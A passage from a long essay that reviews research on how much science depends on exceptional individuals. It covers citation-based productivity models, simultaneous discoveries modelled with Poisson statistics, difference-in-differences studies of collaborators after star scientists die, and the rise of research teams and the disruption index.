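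Scientists did not publish more papers than usual during a streak, so extra attempts don't explain the cluster of hits. A simple version of the Matthew effect doesn't explain it well either. If one great paper lifted the papers after it, the second-best paper would usually follow the best one, but it came before about as often as after. Liu and colleagues also consider the possibility that one good idea yields several papers, which seems a more natural explanation, though citation patterns alone can't confirm it.

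Hot streaks make the comparison between scientists harder to interpret. A scientist whose whole record comes from a hot streak will seem to have a higher Q than one whose streak hasn't started. Liu and colleagues found that forecasts ignoring hot streaks systematically overestimate or underestimate a scientist's future citations.

### Picking top scientists in advance

Some forecasts of scientific careers look very accurate partly because they predict the h-index, which never falls, so the current value already gives much of the future one. An h-index of 20 means having 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. In *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?*, Dong, Johnson and Chawla (2016) accounted for 92% of the variance in computer scientists' h-indexes five years ahead and 75% ten years ahead, and the current h-index was the best predictor. The average number of citations per paper, which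 is closer to what Q measures, had a correlation of only 0.15 with the h-index ten years later.

Sinatra and colleagues had more modest success with Q. They estimated it from each physicist's first 20 papers and used it to predict the h-index after 40 papers. The actual h-index was within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of physicists, compared with the roughly 95% expected if the model's uncertainty estimates were correct. But Q identified Nobel laureates better than total citations, the h-index or the number of papers did, even when it was calculated from early work.

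A funder could not use Q as early as this suggests, because estimating it requires ten years of citations to each paper. Suppose the funder had those citations immediately and chose the 1% of physicists with the best records. With three papers each, the fitted variances imply that the chosen physicists would get about 2.1 times the average number of citations per paper in future. This would rise to about 2.8 times with 20 papers each, and to only 3.1 times if the funder knew everyone's Q exactly. These gains are useful but small compared with the differences between individual papers, since the top 1% of papers in the same model get about ten times the average.

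Exceptional people matter more for the rarest papers, because a paper's impact is the product of its author's Q and the project's luck. The fitted figures imply that the top 1% of physicists by Q write about a fifth of the top 0.1% of papers, and that the top 10% write nearly two thirds. Both estimates depend on the lognormal curve fitting well far into its tail. If they are roughly right, a funder who backed only the top 1% of physicists would miss about four fifths of these papers, even with perfect knowledge of Q.

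## Citation trails and simultaneous discoveries

A scientist who never writes a great paper may still have done work that a great paper built on. Counting each scientist's great papers can't show this, but those papers' reference lists might.

### Whom do important papers cite?

For their 1972 test of the Ortega hypothesis, Jonathan and Stephen Cole took the most-cited paper of each of 84 American university physicists and looked up the people whose work it cited. Nintil reports that nine leading departments had 21% of the physicists but received 60% of the references, and that physicists with at least one honorific award made up 26% of the profession but received 70%. The Coles repeated the exercise with the ten most-cited papers in *Physical Review*, and then with less successful papers, and found that the elite received a disproportionate share each time.

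The Spectator (1972) said the Coles had "demolished" Ortega's idea. *Patterns of Intellectual Influence in Scientific Research* (1970), a study of three sets of physics data, had already concluded that physicists who make important discoveries depend "almost wholly" on a small number of others. "Almost wholly" is too strong for the 1972 figures, in which 30% of the references went to physicists with no awards.

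The result for the less successful papers also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If all papers mostly cite the elite, the reference lists of important papers may only reflect how unequal citations are. For the Newton hypothesis to hold, important papers must rely on the elite more than ordinary papers do.

Bornmann and colleagues made that comparison for about 868,000 papers published in 2003 and the nearly 9.8 million references in them. They sorted the citing and cited papers into classes by citation count. In every field, papers in the top 1% cited other top-1% papers more than lower-ranked papers did. Nintil reads their graph as showing that, in the life sciences, over half of the references in top papers went to the top 1%, compared with somewhat over 20% for life-science papers in general. The difference was much smaller in the physical sciences and smaller still in the social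 sciences.

Authors may just cite whatever is already famous. To check, Bornmann and colleagues looked only at references to papers from 2002, because authors publishing in 2003 could not have known how successful those would become. The results barely changed. But authors could still have chosen papers by well-known people or from well-known journals. The topic matters too, because papers on crowded topics collect many citations, as do the papers they cite, whoever wrote them.

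The Ortega hypothesis requires only that top papers needed some middling work, and one dull measurement can be indispensable. But Bornmann and colleagues took it to predict that top papers and middling papers cite middling work equally often. They acknowledge that a notable share of the references in top papers were to middling papers, and that nobody knows whether the top papers would have been possible without that work.

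### What reference lists leave out

M. H. and B. R. MacRoberts objected in 1986 that reference lists are incomplete. If a paper builds on ten earlier ones and the next author cites only that paper, it gets all the credit. Nintil notes that Einstein's early papers formally cited nobody, although Mach and Planck had influenced him. Experimenters also depend on instruments and techniques that many people improved over the years, but they seldom mention these contributions when they report a result.

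Nintil replies that modern authors cite much more fully, and that adding the missing citations would probably make the distribution even more unequal. If every paper that mentions PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, cited the already famous 1986 paper on it, that paper's citation count would grow enormously. Nintil admits this is an untested assumption. It seems right for techniques with a well-known inventor, but less likely for the technicians who kept an apparatus running or the people who compiled tables of measurements, since they have no famous paper for anyone to cite.

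The Coles relied instead on their point about functional equivalents, which they applied to technicians too. But a group can be indispensable even if every member is easy to replace. A hospital can replace any one nurse, for example, but it can't run without nurses.

### Could physics have managed with fewer physicists?

The Coles tentatively concluded that physics could train fewer people without slowing down. Nearly half of the articles that *Physical Review* published in 1963 had at most one citation in the 1966 index. The Coles also doubted that ordinary physicists were needed as teachers, because members of the elite had mostly trained under other members. Just nine universities had awarded doctorates to 69% of the members of the National Academy of Sciences.

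One of the Coles and a colleague named Meyer tested this conclusion in a 1985 study that Nintil describes. The number of new assistant professors of physics had risen and then fallen between 1963 and 1975. If the extra recruits in the years of high hiring had mostly been weaker, a smaller proportion of those cohorts should have produced work that others cited, but the proportion hardly changed. Many recruits had little visible impact (45% of those hired between 1963 and 1965 received no citations in 11 years), but hiring fewer people did not selectively exclude them. Cole and Meyer concluded that scientific advance depends on how many people enter science, and explicitly withdrew support from the 1972 suggestion.

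A small elite may therefore do most of the work that other physicists use, but the size of that elite still depends on the size of the profession. Nintil correctly objects that a department could avoid hiring the weaker recruits if it could identify them beforehand, but the departments in this study apparently couldn't identify them.

### Discoveries made more than once

Reference lists show what scientists used, but not what they would have used if a particular paper had never existed. To study that, sociologists turned to multiple discoveries, or "multiples". In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor. Well-known multiples include calculus (Newton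 and Leibniz) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). The idea that multiples matter also occurred to several people independently. Merton found that Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein, among many others, had all remarked on them.

Merton went further and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples. He thought that when a discovery has only one discoverer, it is usually because the announcement stopped other people from making it. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose results remained unknown after his death until others found them again. This example is less convincing than it looks, because historians can recognise an old note as a discovery largely when later scientists have reached the same result. If Cavendish also wrote down an insight that nobody has had since, a historian might well take it for a mistake.

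Merton thought great scientists could matter even if others would have made all their discoveries anyway. By his definition, a genius is replaceable, but only by many other people. As evidence, he pointed out that undeniably great scientists had each made many discoveries that others also made independently.

Suppose a physicist makes 20 discoveries, and three years after each one, a different person makes it independently. None of the discoveries depended on her, but it takes 20 people to replace her. If the discoveries are unrelated, then without her each would arrive three years late, and the field as a whole would be three years behind. If each one builds on the last, the delays could add up to 60 years.

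Merton also denied that the extra discoverers in a multiple were superfluous. Scientists often overlook a discovery the first time, so a second announcement gives it another chance. Hard problems also need several attempts. If ten groups each have a one-in-five chance of solving a problem, there is an 89% chance that at least one will solve it, and on average two will. If a funder saw the two identical solutions and supported only one group next time, the chance of success would fall to 20%.

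### How many multiples would chance produce?

Dean Simonton, who spent a decade collecting 1,434 multiples, compared such lists with what chance would produce. When many scientists work independently and each has a small chance of making a particular discovery, the number who make it approximately follows a Poisson distribution. If the average number is m, the probability that exactly k people make the discovery is

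P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

At m = 1, the probability that nobody makes the discovery is e^(−1), or about 37%. The probability that exactly one person does is the same. That leaves about 26% for two or more.

| Average number of discoverers (m) | Nobody | One person | Two or more | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
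| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If each possible discovery had an average of one discoverer, multiples would be common, but scientists would still miss more than a third of the discoveries open to them. A discovery becomes 95% certain only when the average reaches three, and at that average 84% of the discoveries made should be multiples. Ogburn and Thomas's list can't show whether the true figure is 84% or 5%, because they did not count the discoveries that only one person made.

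We can also use the model to estimate how replaceable a discoverer is. If we remove one discoverer, the number of other people who make the discovery still averages m, since they all work independently. At m = 1, there is a 37% chance that nobody else makes it in the period the model covers. Under the same conditions, people would make 63% of those missed discoveries in a second period of equal length. Multiples are therefore better evidence that a discovery would have come eventually than that it would have come soon.

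The same average probably doesn't apply to every discovery. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, examined four collections of multiples, including Merton's and Simonton's, and found more cases with a large number of discoverers than a Poisson distribution allows. One explanation is that some discoveries have a much higher m than others. Suppose m is 0.2 for half of all possible discoveries and 1.8 for the rest, which keeps the average at 1. Two or more people then make 28% of them, about the same as before, but nobody makes 49%, up from 37%. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but their data fit better with the view that some are nearly certain and others are easy to miss.

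One of their four collections also uses a doubtful method based on the disruption index, which measures whether later papers cite a work without also citing the papers it built on. Li and colleagues treat highly disruptive papers as multiples if they have the same most-cited reference, because each seems to have displaced it. This works for Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who separately reformulated Gödel's incompleteness results in 1936 and 1937. But two papers can displace the same reference without solving the same problem, and the second author may have read the first. The index can also miss real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that if one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, the index wrongly treats later papers that cite both as evidence that the cited paper was still needed.

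### How often do scientists duplicate one another?

To find out how common multiples are, researchers also have to count discoveries that were made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts. In Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. A career contains many projects, so this doesn't mean that most results are multiples. Only 1.2% said they had already been beaten to the result of their current project. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, the risk per project was around 2.5%.

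Hill and Stein got a similar figure from structural biology, the study of proteins' three-dimensional shapes. Journals often require authors to deposit a model of the protein in a shared database, and it usually stays confidential until they publish. The deposits therefore show when two teams were working on the same or a closely related protein without seeing each other's results. This happened for 2.9% of proteins.

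Bikard searched PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets, as people do when two papers support the same point. He found 10,927 pairs. The two papers in a pair tend to have similar texts and to come out at about the same time, often one after the other in the same issue of a journal. The pairs are more useful for studying simultaneous discoveries than for estimating how rare they are, because the method can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and enough of the papers citing them are available in full.

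Clancy uses the 2–3% figure to estimate how soon someone else would have made a typical discovery. If a rival has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. This assumes that the annual chance stays constant, although it could rise as related knowledge grows or fall as the field loses interest.

Scientists who make important discoveries seem to have more potential replacements. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would get, using only what scientists knew before starting work on it. More teams worked on proteins with higher predicted citations, and the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received an average of 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. If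 a rival has a 10% chance of publishing an important result each year, the chance that no rival has published it after 20 years is 12%.

Clancy concludes that discoveries are hardest to replace when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people were looking for them. His review also describes what happened when politics kept researchers apart. After the First World War cut scientists off from those in enemy countries, the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he got help from a Soviet mathematician whose colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems.

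The protein figures are better evidence about developing ideas than about originating them. Everyone in structural biology already knows that an unsolved protein structure is worth solving, and the methods are well established. A race between two teams shows that either could have solved the structure, but not that someone else would have thought of a new kind of problem.

### Natural selection and general relativity

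Natural selection is a clear case of simultaneous discovery. Charles Darwin had kept his theory unpublished for about 20 years when, in 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay containing much the same idea, and their friends arranged a joint announcement. Without Darwin, the idea would probably have reached print at about the same time. Brooke notes in the *London Review of Books* that such cases seem to support the view that an innovation becomes irresistible once enough facts are available. But many naturalists knew the relevant facts, and very few drew the conclusion.

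Wallace would have had more trouble replacing *On the Origin of Species*, in which Darwin set out the evidence he had spent two decades collecting. If Darwin had died young, biologists might have had the theory just as early but taken much longer to believe it. Darwin would have been easier to replace as the theory's originator than as the person who developed it.

General relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, has no comparable second discoverer. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that started him on the theory, and he published the final equations in November 1915. The mathematician David Hilbert presented closely related work the same month, but he had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory a few months earlier. Hilbert's work suggests that somebody else could have completed the theory, but it isn't evidence that anybody else would have started it.

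Einstein did have competitors on the broader problem. His special theory of relativity had made Newton's law of gravity untenable in 1905, and physicists knew they needed a replacement. Gunnar Nordström proposed one before Einstein had finished, but it predicted Mercury's orbit incorrectly. By Clancy's reasoning, a problem already recognised as important attracts other solvers, so physicists would probably have kept trying until a theory fitted the observations. It is much less certain how long they would have taken to think of curved space and time. The lack of a second discoverer doesn't help answer this, because once Einstein had published, nobody who followed physics could discover the theory independently.

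## What happens when a leading scientist dies, leaves or arrives

Scientists sometimes leave their fields suddenly because they die or a government drives them out. Researchers can then see how a field develops without a particular person, although nobody can rerun the physics of 1907 without Einstein.

The unexpected loss of a scientist is better evidence of how much research depends on individuals than counts of papers are, because scientists choose whom they work with. Suppose a famous biologist's collaborators publish twice as much as other people in the field. She may be making them more productive, or she may only agree to work with people who already were. A sudden death ends the collaboration for a reason unrelated to how good the collaborators are, so if their output then falls, she was probably contributing to it. Similarly, a rise in output after a scientist unexpectedly arrives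 would suggest that the newcomer contributed to it.

Output also rises and falls with age, so researchers need a comparison group. If the biologist's collaborators drop from ten papers a year to eight after her death, while similar scientists whose famous collaborator lived drop from ten to nine, the death accounts for one lost paper a year, not two. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison.

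### Collaborators who lose a star

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, made this comparison for American life scientists. They started with 10,349 stars, about 5% of the profession, who had unusually large grants, many citations or patents, membership of the National Academy of Sciences, or major awards early or midway through their careers. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The researchers identified about 5,000 medical school faculty members who had coauthored papers with these 112 stars, and matched each one with a scientist who had a similar career and had coauthored with a star who did not die.

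After the death, the coauthors' yearly output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group. This measure gives more weight to papers in journals whose articles are cited more. Excluding papers written with the star, output fell by about 5%. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and output never recovered, so grief is an unlikely explanation.

Azoulay and colleagues' estimate shrank as they revised the paper. They put the decline at 8–18% in a 2007 draft covering 137 stars and at 5–10% in a December 2008 draft covering 161. The final version, which counts only sudden deaths, has the lowest figures and the cleanest design.

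The typical coauthor had written only one paper with the star, about eight years before the star died. Even coauthors with one or two joint papers lost about 7% of their output, and closer collaborators did not lose significantly more. The decline therefore can't be mainly due to losing the star's help on current projects.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had been steering grants and favours towards their friends. Coauthors did not suffer more if they were the star's former trainees, or if the star or many of the star's collaborators had sat on a grant panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The panel test is weak because fewer than 5% of the stars had served on a panel in their last five years. The researchers also had no data on the stars' influence over journal editors.

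Coauthors lost more output when their research was more similar to the star's. Azoulay and colleagues measured similarity by how many of the keywords on the coauthor's papers also appeared on the star's, excluding papers the two wrote together. The estimates imply that the quarter of coauthors with the most overlap lost about 17% of their output, compared with about 6% for the rest. Coauthors of the most-cited stars also lost more than coauthors of other stars (about 11% against 3%), though this difference was only marginally significant. The amount of grant money the star had controlled made no clear difference. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors lost a source of ideas, but they admit that the case is circumstantial.

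A 5% fall adds up because each star had 47 collaborators on average. If each lost 5% of the output they produced without the star, the total loss would be roughly the output of two and a half typical collaborators, on top of the star's own papers. One death therefore causes a substantial loss, unless someone else fills the gap.

### Are the best researchers the ones whom others miss most?

A scientist can publish a lot without helping colleagues much. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, tried to separate productivity from helpfulness by studying 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008, each matched with a living immunologist of similar age, output and citations. To measure helpfulness, he used software to collect the names of people thanked in 50,541 articles in *The Journal of Immunology*. He counted scientists as helpful if they had been in the top 20% for acknowledgements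 in any year, and as productive if they had reached the top 5% for both citations and quality-weighted papers.

He then looked at the quality-weighted output that coauthors produced without the dead scientist:

| Immunologist who died | Number | Average citations | Change in coauthors' output, compared with the last group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive and helpful | 35 | 4,905 | −16% |
| Helpful only | 28 | 977 | −14% |
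| Productive only | 17 | 2,107 | no clear difference |
| Neither | 69 | 495 | – |

After a scientist died, their coauthors published as many papers as before, but in less prominent journals. The decline was larger if the scientist had given them advice and criticism rather than materials or technical help.

The top row alone is weak evidence that helpfulness matters. The productive and helpful immunologists had more than twice as many citations as those who were only productive, so their coauthors may have suffered because they lost a better scientist. The second row is stronger evidence, because the immunologists in it had fewer than half as many citations as the productive but unhelpful group, and their coauthors still suffered when they died.

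However, Oettl's study included only 17 productive but unhelpful scientists, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of their deaths. Acknowledgements are also an imperfect measure of helpfulness, because authors sometimes thank people for being powerful. Oettl could not reliably tell from obituaries whether a death was sudden, though he found no decline in the scientists' own work beforehand. Even so, his results suggest that a scientist's own output may be a poor guide to how much others depend on them.

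### Losing an ordinary partner

Azoulay and colleagues expected the deaths of "humdrum" coauthors to have smaller effects than the deaths of stars, but they did not test this. If scientists lose just as much when an ordinary coauthor dies, then the losses after a star's death are not evidence that stars are special.

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, come close to the missing test, although they studied inventors rather than academic scientists. They linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each one to a living inventor born in the same year with the same number of patent applications. They then compared about 14,000 co-inventors of the dead inventors with about 13,000 co-inventors of the living ones.

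Eight years after the death, the surviving partners were earning about 4% (or $7,000 a year) less than they otherwise would have. Their citation-weighted patents were down 15%. Averaged over all the years after the death, that fall was about 9%, nearly the same as the 8% fall in output among the coauthors of star scientists who died.

But most of the inventors who died were not stars. They had applied for an average of 2.5 patents each, compared with about 12 for the partners who survived them, and the survivor was often the more accomplished of the two.

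Losing a less prolific collaborator can hurt a prolific inventor because the two can no longer produce patents together. Jaravel and colleagues found that these lost joint patents made up most of the damage, which was concentrated among people who had worked together closely. The survivors' other patents declined much less. Partnerships also seemed to become more valuable as two people learned to work together over several projects, so a new partner of equal ability can't immediately replace the old one. Losing an exceptional inventor did more damage, but such inventors were too few to explain the average effect.

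The two studies probably capture different kinds of dependence. In the life sciences, even people who had written only one paper with the star, years earlier, lost output if they worked on similar subjects. Among inventors, the loss came mainly from close working partnerships. The first pattern fits the idea that a few people supply ideas to many others, while the second could arise even if everyone had the same ability. A drop in collaborators' output alone doesn't show which kind of dependence is involved.

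### Scientists whom the Nazis dismissed

When the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities, many left at once, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their colleagues' work. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these dismissals to study the scientists who stayed. Jaravel and colleagues report his finding that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a researcher's publication record by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

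The harm did not seem to extend to colleagues who had only worked in the same place. According to Oettl, Waldinger found no effect on the output of other scientists in the same department, even those with the same specialism. Jaravel and colleagues checked what happened to dead inventors' coworkers and likewise concluded that the harm among inventors did not come from disruption of the firm. They cite George Borjas and Kirk Doran's work on Soviet mathematicians as further evidence that direct collaborators matter.

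Among the star life scientists, too, coauthors at the same institution were not hurt more by the star's death than coauthors elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues warn that this result is hard to interpret on its own, because local coauthors lose the star's help in competing for resources such as laboratory space, while the institution may compensate for the death. But universities often claim that hiring a star will improve the work of everyone nearby, and that benefit did not appear in any of three quite different settings. The people who depend on a leading scientist seem to be those who work with them or on the same problems, and many of them are in other cities.

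### Newcomers after a star's death

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. On this view, losing an eminent scientist might help a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea by following whole areas of research, including people who had never worked with the scientist who died.

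They defined a star's subfields using the papers on which the star was last author (usually the head of the laboratory) in the five years before death. For each paper, they used a PubMed search tool to find others on closely related topics. The tool compares keywords, titles and abstracts, not citations or collaborations. One of their examples is the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003. He had been last author on 12 papers in his final five years, and the tool returned 72 articles related to one of them. Each such cluster counts as a subfield, so the subfields are very narrow.

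The 452 stars in the study worked in 3,076 of these subfields. The researchers compared these subfields with about 31,000 subfields of living stars, chosen by matching the original papers on journal, year, number of authors, citations and the star's age. They left the stars' own papers out of the count so that a star's death would not automatically reduce it.

After a death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Total activity rose by about 5%, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

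Those figures are consistent because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers. A 20.7% fall in their output lowers the total by a little over 2%, while an 8.6% rise in the other 89% raises it by nearly 8%. The increase built up over time and occurred whether the star had died suddenly or after a long illness.

The extra papers came mostly from people who had not been active in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere, and most of the growth came from papers that did not build on the star's work. The increase was largest among the most heavily cited papers, while the number of little-cited papers may have fallen slightly.

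These newcomers did not overturn their fields, and their papers did not score as highly disruptive on the disruption index. According to Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), Azoulay thinks the changes are probably normal science rather than paradigm shifts, using Thomas Kuhn's term for work in which a consensus moves gradually. Dean Simonton, who compiled the large collection of multiple discoveries, told the magazine that it is still significant that even normal science depends on the presence of individual stars.

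### How a death can harm collaborators and help a field

It may seem odd that the same event reduces the output of the people closest to a star and attracts good work from others. But the 2010 study followed people, while the 2019 study followed subjects. A biologist who stops working on yeast reproduction after her coauthor's death and starts working on something else disappears from the subfield, but she hasn't stopped doing science. This may be why collaborators' papers in the star's subfields fell by about 21%, while their output on all subjects fell by only about 8%. (The samples and measures differ, so the gap between the two figures is only suggestive.)

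Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers' total output did not rise. The newcomers' papers in the star's subfields displaced papers they would have written in other areas. Counting only papers in those subfields would make the death look like a gain for science, when much of the change came from researchers switching subjects.

It is harder to say whether the newcomers' move into the star's subfields was worthwhile. The papers they wrote there were often highly cited, but nobody knows how good the papers they gave up would have been. In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". They left this out of the published abstract, and in the published paper they call the implications for social welfare ambiguous. I think they were right to be more cautious. They point out that a leader who keeps outsiders away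 may help a young field by letting people build on shared assumptions and methods. The prospect of controlling a field may also encourage scientists to take risks.

The details don't entirely fit Planck's account either. The subfields that gained most were those where the star's work had been losing momentum, as he would have expected. But the effect came mostly from stars who died relatively young, and was small for older stars. If progress depended mainly on an ageing generation dying off, the deaths of older stars should have had at least as large an effect.

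### What keeps outsiders away?

Very few of the stars were in a position to keep competitors out by rejecting their grants and papers. In the five years before they died, three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel and another three edited journals. Leaving these six out hardly changed the results.

Azoulay and colleagues suggest instead that outsiders don't think it's worth challenging someone so eminent. The growth after a death occurred mainly in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. It also seemed weaker where the star's collaborators formed a tight group, sat on grant panels or held much of the subfield's funding, though not all of these differences were statistically significant. These comparisons can't establish what caused the differences, because the subfields weren't assigned to the groups at random.

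A less sinister possibility is that a star who is good at answering a field's questions leaves fewer of them for others, so sensible newcomers go where there is more to do. When the star dies, more questions are left for them to work on. The newcomers cite different sources, which counts somewhat against this explanation, since people who were only finishing the star's work should have cited it more. But outsiders who take up an open question will naturally use the methods they already know, which could also explain the different sources.

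The newcomers worked on the same questions and wrote papers that did well, but they took the research in a different direction. They show that a field can keep producing as much good work after losing a star, but can't replace the particular discoveries the star would have made next.

### The discovery that never came

None of these studies can count those discoveries. The 2019 study leaves out the star's own papers. This is the right way to measure how others respond, but it means the 5% increase doesn't account for the papers the star would have written. If one of those papers would have changed the field, the subfield could be worse off even with more good papers.

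Comparisons of this kind are especially likely to miss the loss of a very important discovery. Suppose a scientist who died would have invented a technique useful throughout biology. The comparison group would have to do without it too, so both groups would be worse off by the same amount and the difference between them would be zero. These designs are good at detecting local losses but bad at detecting losses that everybody shares, and the loss of a great discovery would usually be shared.

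The deaths also tend to come late in a career. The stars in the 2010 study died at an average age of 57, and those in the 2019 study at a median age of 61. Most of the physicists whom Sinatra and colleagues followed had published their best paper within 20 years of their first. If life scientists are similar, most of these stars had already made their main contribution, and their fields had absorbed it. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge in *Superstar Extinction* that a full account would have to include the benefits the field received while the star was alive, and they can think of no experiment that would measure these.

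Averages can also hide the effect of a few exceptional people. An elite that makes up 5% of a profession is too broad to include only scientists comparable to Newton. Suppose that 99 deaths out of 100 each reduce collaborators' output by 5% and the remaining death reduces it by 50%. The average reduction would be 5.45%, too close to 5% to distinguish with data like these. The studies therefore apply to typical leading scientists, who seem valuable to the people around them but not indispensable to the volume of work in their fields. These results leave open whether a much smaller number of scientists matter far more.

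If Einstein had died in 1916, economists could have tracked his coauthors and counted the newcomers to gravitation, but they couldn't have learned how much general relativity depended on him, because he had already published it. For that, he would have had to die before he thought of the theory, and economists would then have had no reason to look for a missing theory of curved space and time until somebody else proposed one.

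## Teams and single authors compared in papers and patents

Einstein was the sole author of his work on general relativity, but physicists now seldom publish alone. In science and engineering, the average paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Expensive equipment can't be the only reason, because teams also became more common in subjects that need very little of it. Teams of two or more wrote 19% of mathematics papers in 1955 and 57% in 2000, and in the social sciences their share rose from 17.5% to 51.5%. The average patent had 1.7 inventors in 1975 and 2.3 in 2000. In the arts and humanities, however, single authors still wrote over 90% of papers.

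Team papers also get more citations. In science and engineering, they received on average 1.7 times as many as single-author papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many by 2000. Teams have more people to cite their own earlier work, but leaving out self-citations lowers the ratio by only 5–10%. Growth in team size doesn't fully explain the increase, because the ratio also rose for papers with exactly two authors, from 1.30 in the 1950s to 1.74 in the 1990s.

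The biggest change was among the most-cited papers. In the 1950s, a scientist working alone was more likely than a team to write a paper that nobody cited, but also more likely to write one of the most-cited papers. By 2000, a team paper in science and engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a single-author paper to get at least 1,000 citations. In patents, lone inventors were no more likely than teams to produce the most-cited work even in the 1970s. *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration* (Chen, Qiao and Zhang, 2025) similarly found that larger teams have written a growing proportion of highly cited economics papers, although some of that growth would be expected just because larger teams have become more common.

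None of this proves that joining a team improves a scientist's work, because scientists choose their partners and projects. Teams also use more labour. The average paper in 2000 had 3.5 authors, and the average team paper had more, because the first figure includes papers by one person. Author lists don't show how long each person worked, but if each team member spent as long on a paper as a single author does, teams earned at most about 0.6 times as many citations for the same amount of work.

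### Why researchers need partners

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, attributes the growth of teams to the growth of knowledge. Scientists have to learn what is already known before they can add to it, he points out, and this takes more work as knowledge accumulates. They can study for longer or specialize more narrowly, but if they specialize, they will need partners who know the rest.

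Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the original idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to the history Jones quotes, the engineer Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. One person had the idea, which fits the claim about originating and developing, but Faggin, who developed it, may have been the hardest to replace.

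Jones tested his explanation on American patents from 1975 to 1999. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone also became about 6% less likely each decade to switch technical fields between patents, which suggests that they were specialising more. He left teams out of this test because a team's patent doesn't show which member supplied which expertise. The age result is less secure because he found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they weren't a random sample.

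He also estimated how much earlier knowledge each invention rested on by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Inventions with more patents behind them tended to have larger teams. Drug patents, for instance, averaged 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41.

Inventors in fields with more to learn started at about the same age as other inventors. In 31 of 36 technical categories, the average age at first patent was about 29. Jones explains this with a model in which people choose their field. If drug research required five more years of study than toy design for the same expected income, fewer people would choose it. In the model, inventors in every field therefore study for about as long, and those in fields with more to learn master a smaller part of the subject.

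In the model, how much education a person needs depends on the breadth of their knowledge multiplied by its depth. If the depth of a field doubles and people study no longer than before, each can cover only half as much of it. An invention that draws on the whole field would then need twice as many specialists.

If Jones is right, the physics of 1915 is a poor guide to how much one person can do now. A single scientist could still have the first idea, as Hoff did, but would be less likely to complete the work alone.

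### The disruption index

Citation totals can't show whether teams originate ideas or develop them, because both kinds of work can become famous. The disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017, was an attempt to separate them. It is

(i − j) / (i + j + k)

where i is the number of later papers that cite the paper in question but none of its sources, j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its sources, and k is the number that cite at least one source but not the paper. The index runs from −1 for the most developmental papers to 1 for the most disruptive.

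Suppose that 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it together with its sources, and 20 cite only the sources. The index is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. If the first two numbers were reversed, the index would be −0.4, although the paper would still have 80 citations.

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) illustrates the difference with two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. One, by Per Bak and colleagues, introduced self-organised criticality, the idea that some systems drift towards a state in which a small disturbance can set off an avalanche. Most later papers that cite it don't cite its sources. The other, by Davis and colleagues, reported a Bose–Einstein condensate of sodium atoms, a state of matter in which extremely cold atoms behave as one quantum object. Later papers almost always cite it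 together with earlier work. The Davis paper contributed to a Nobel Prize, so a paper that develops earlier work can still be important.

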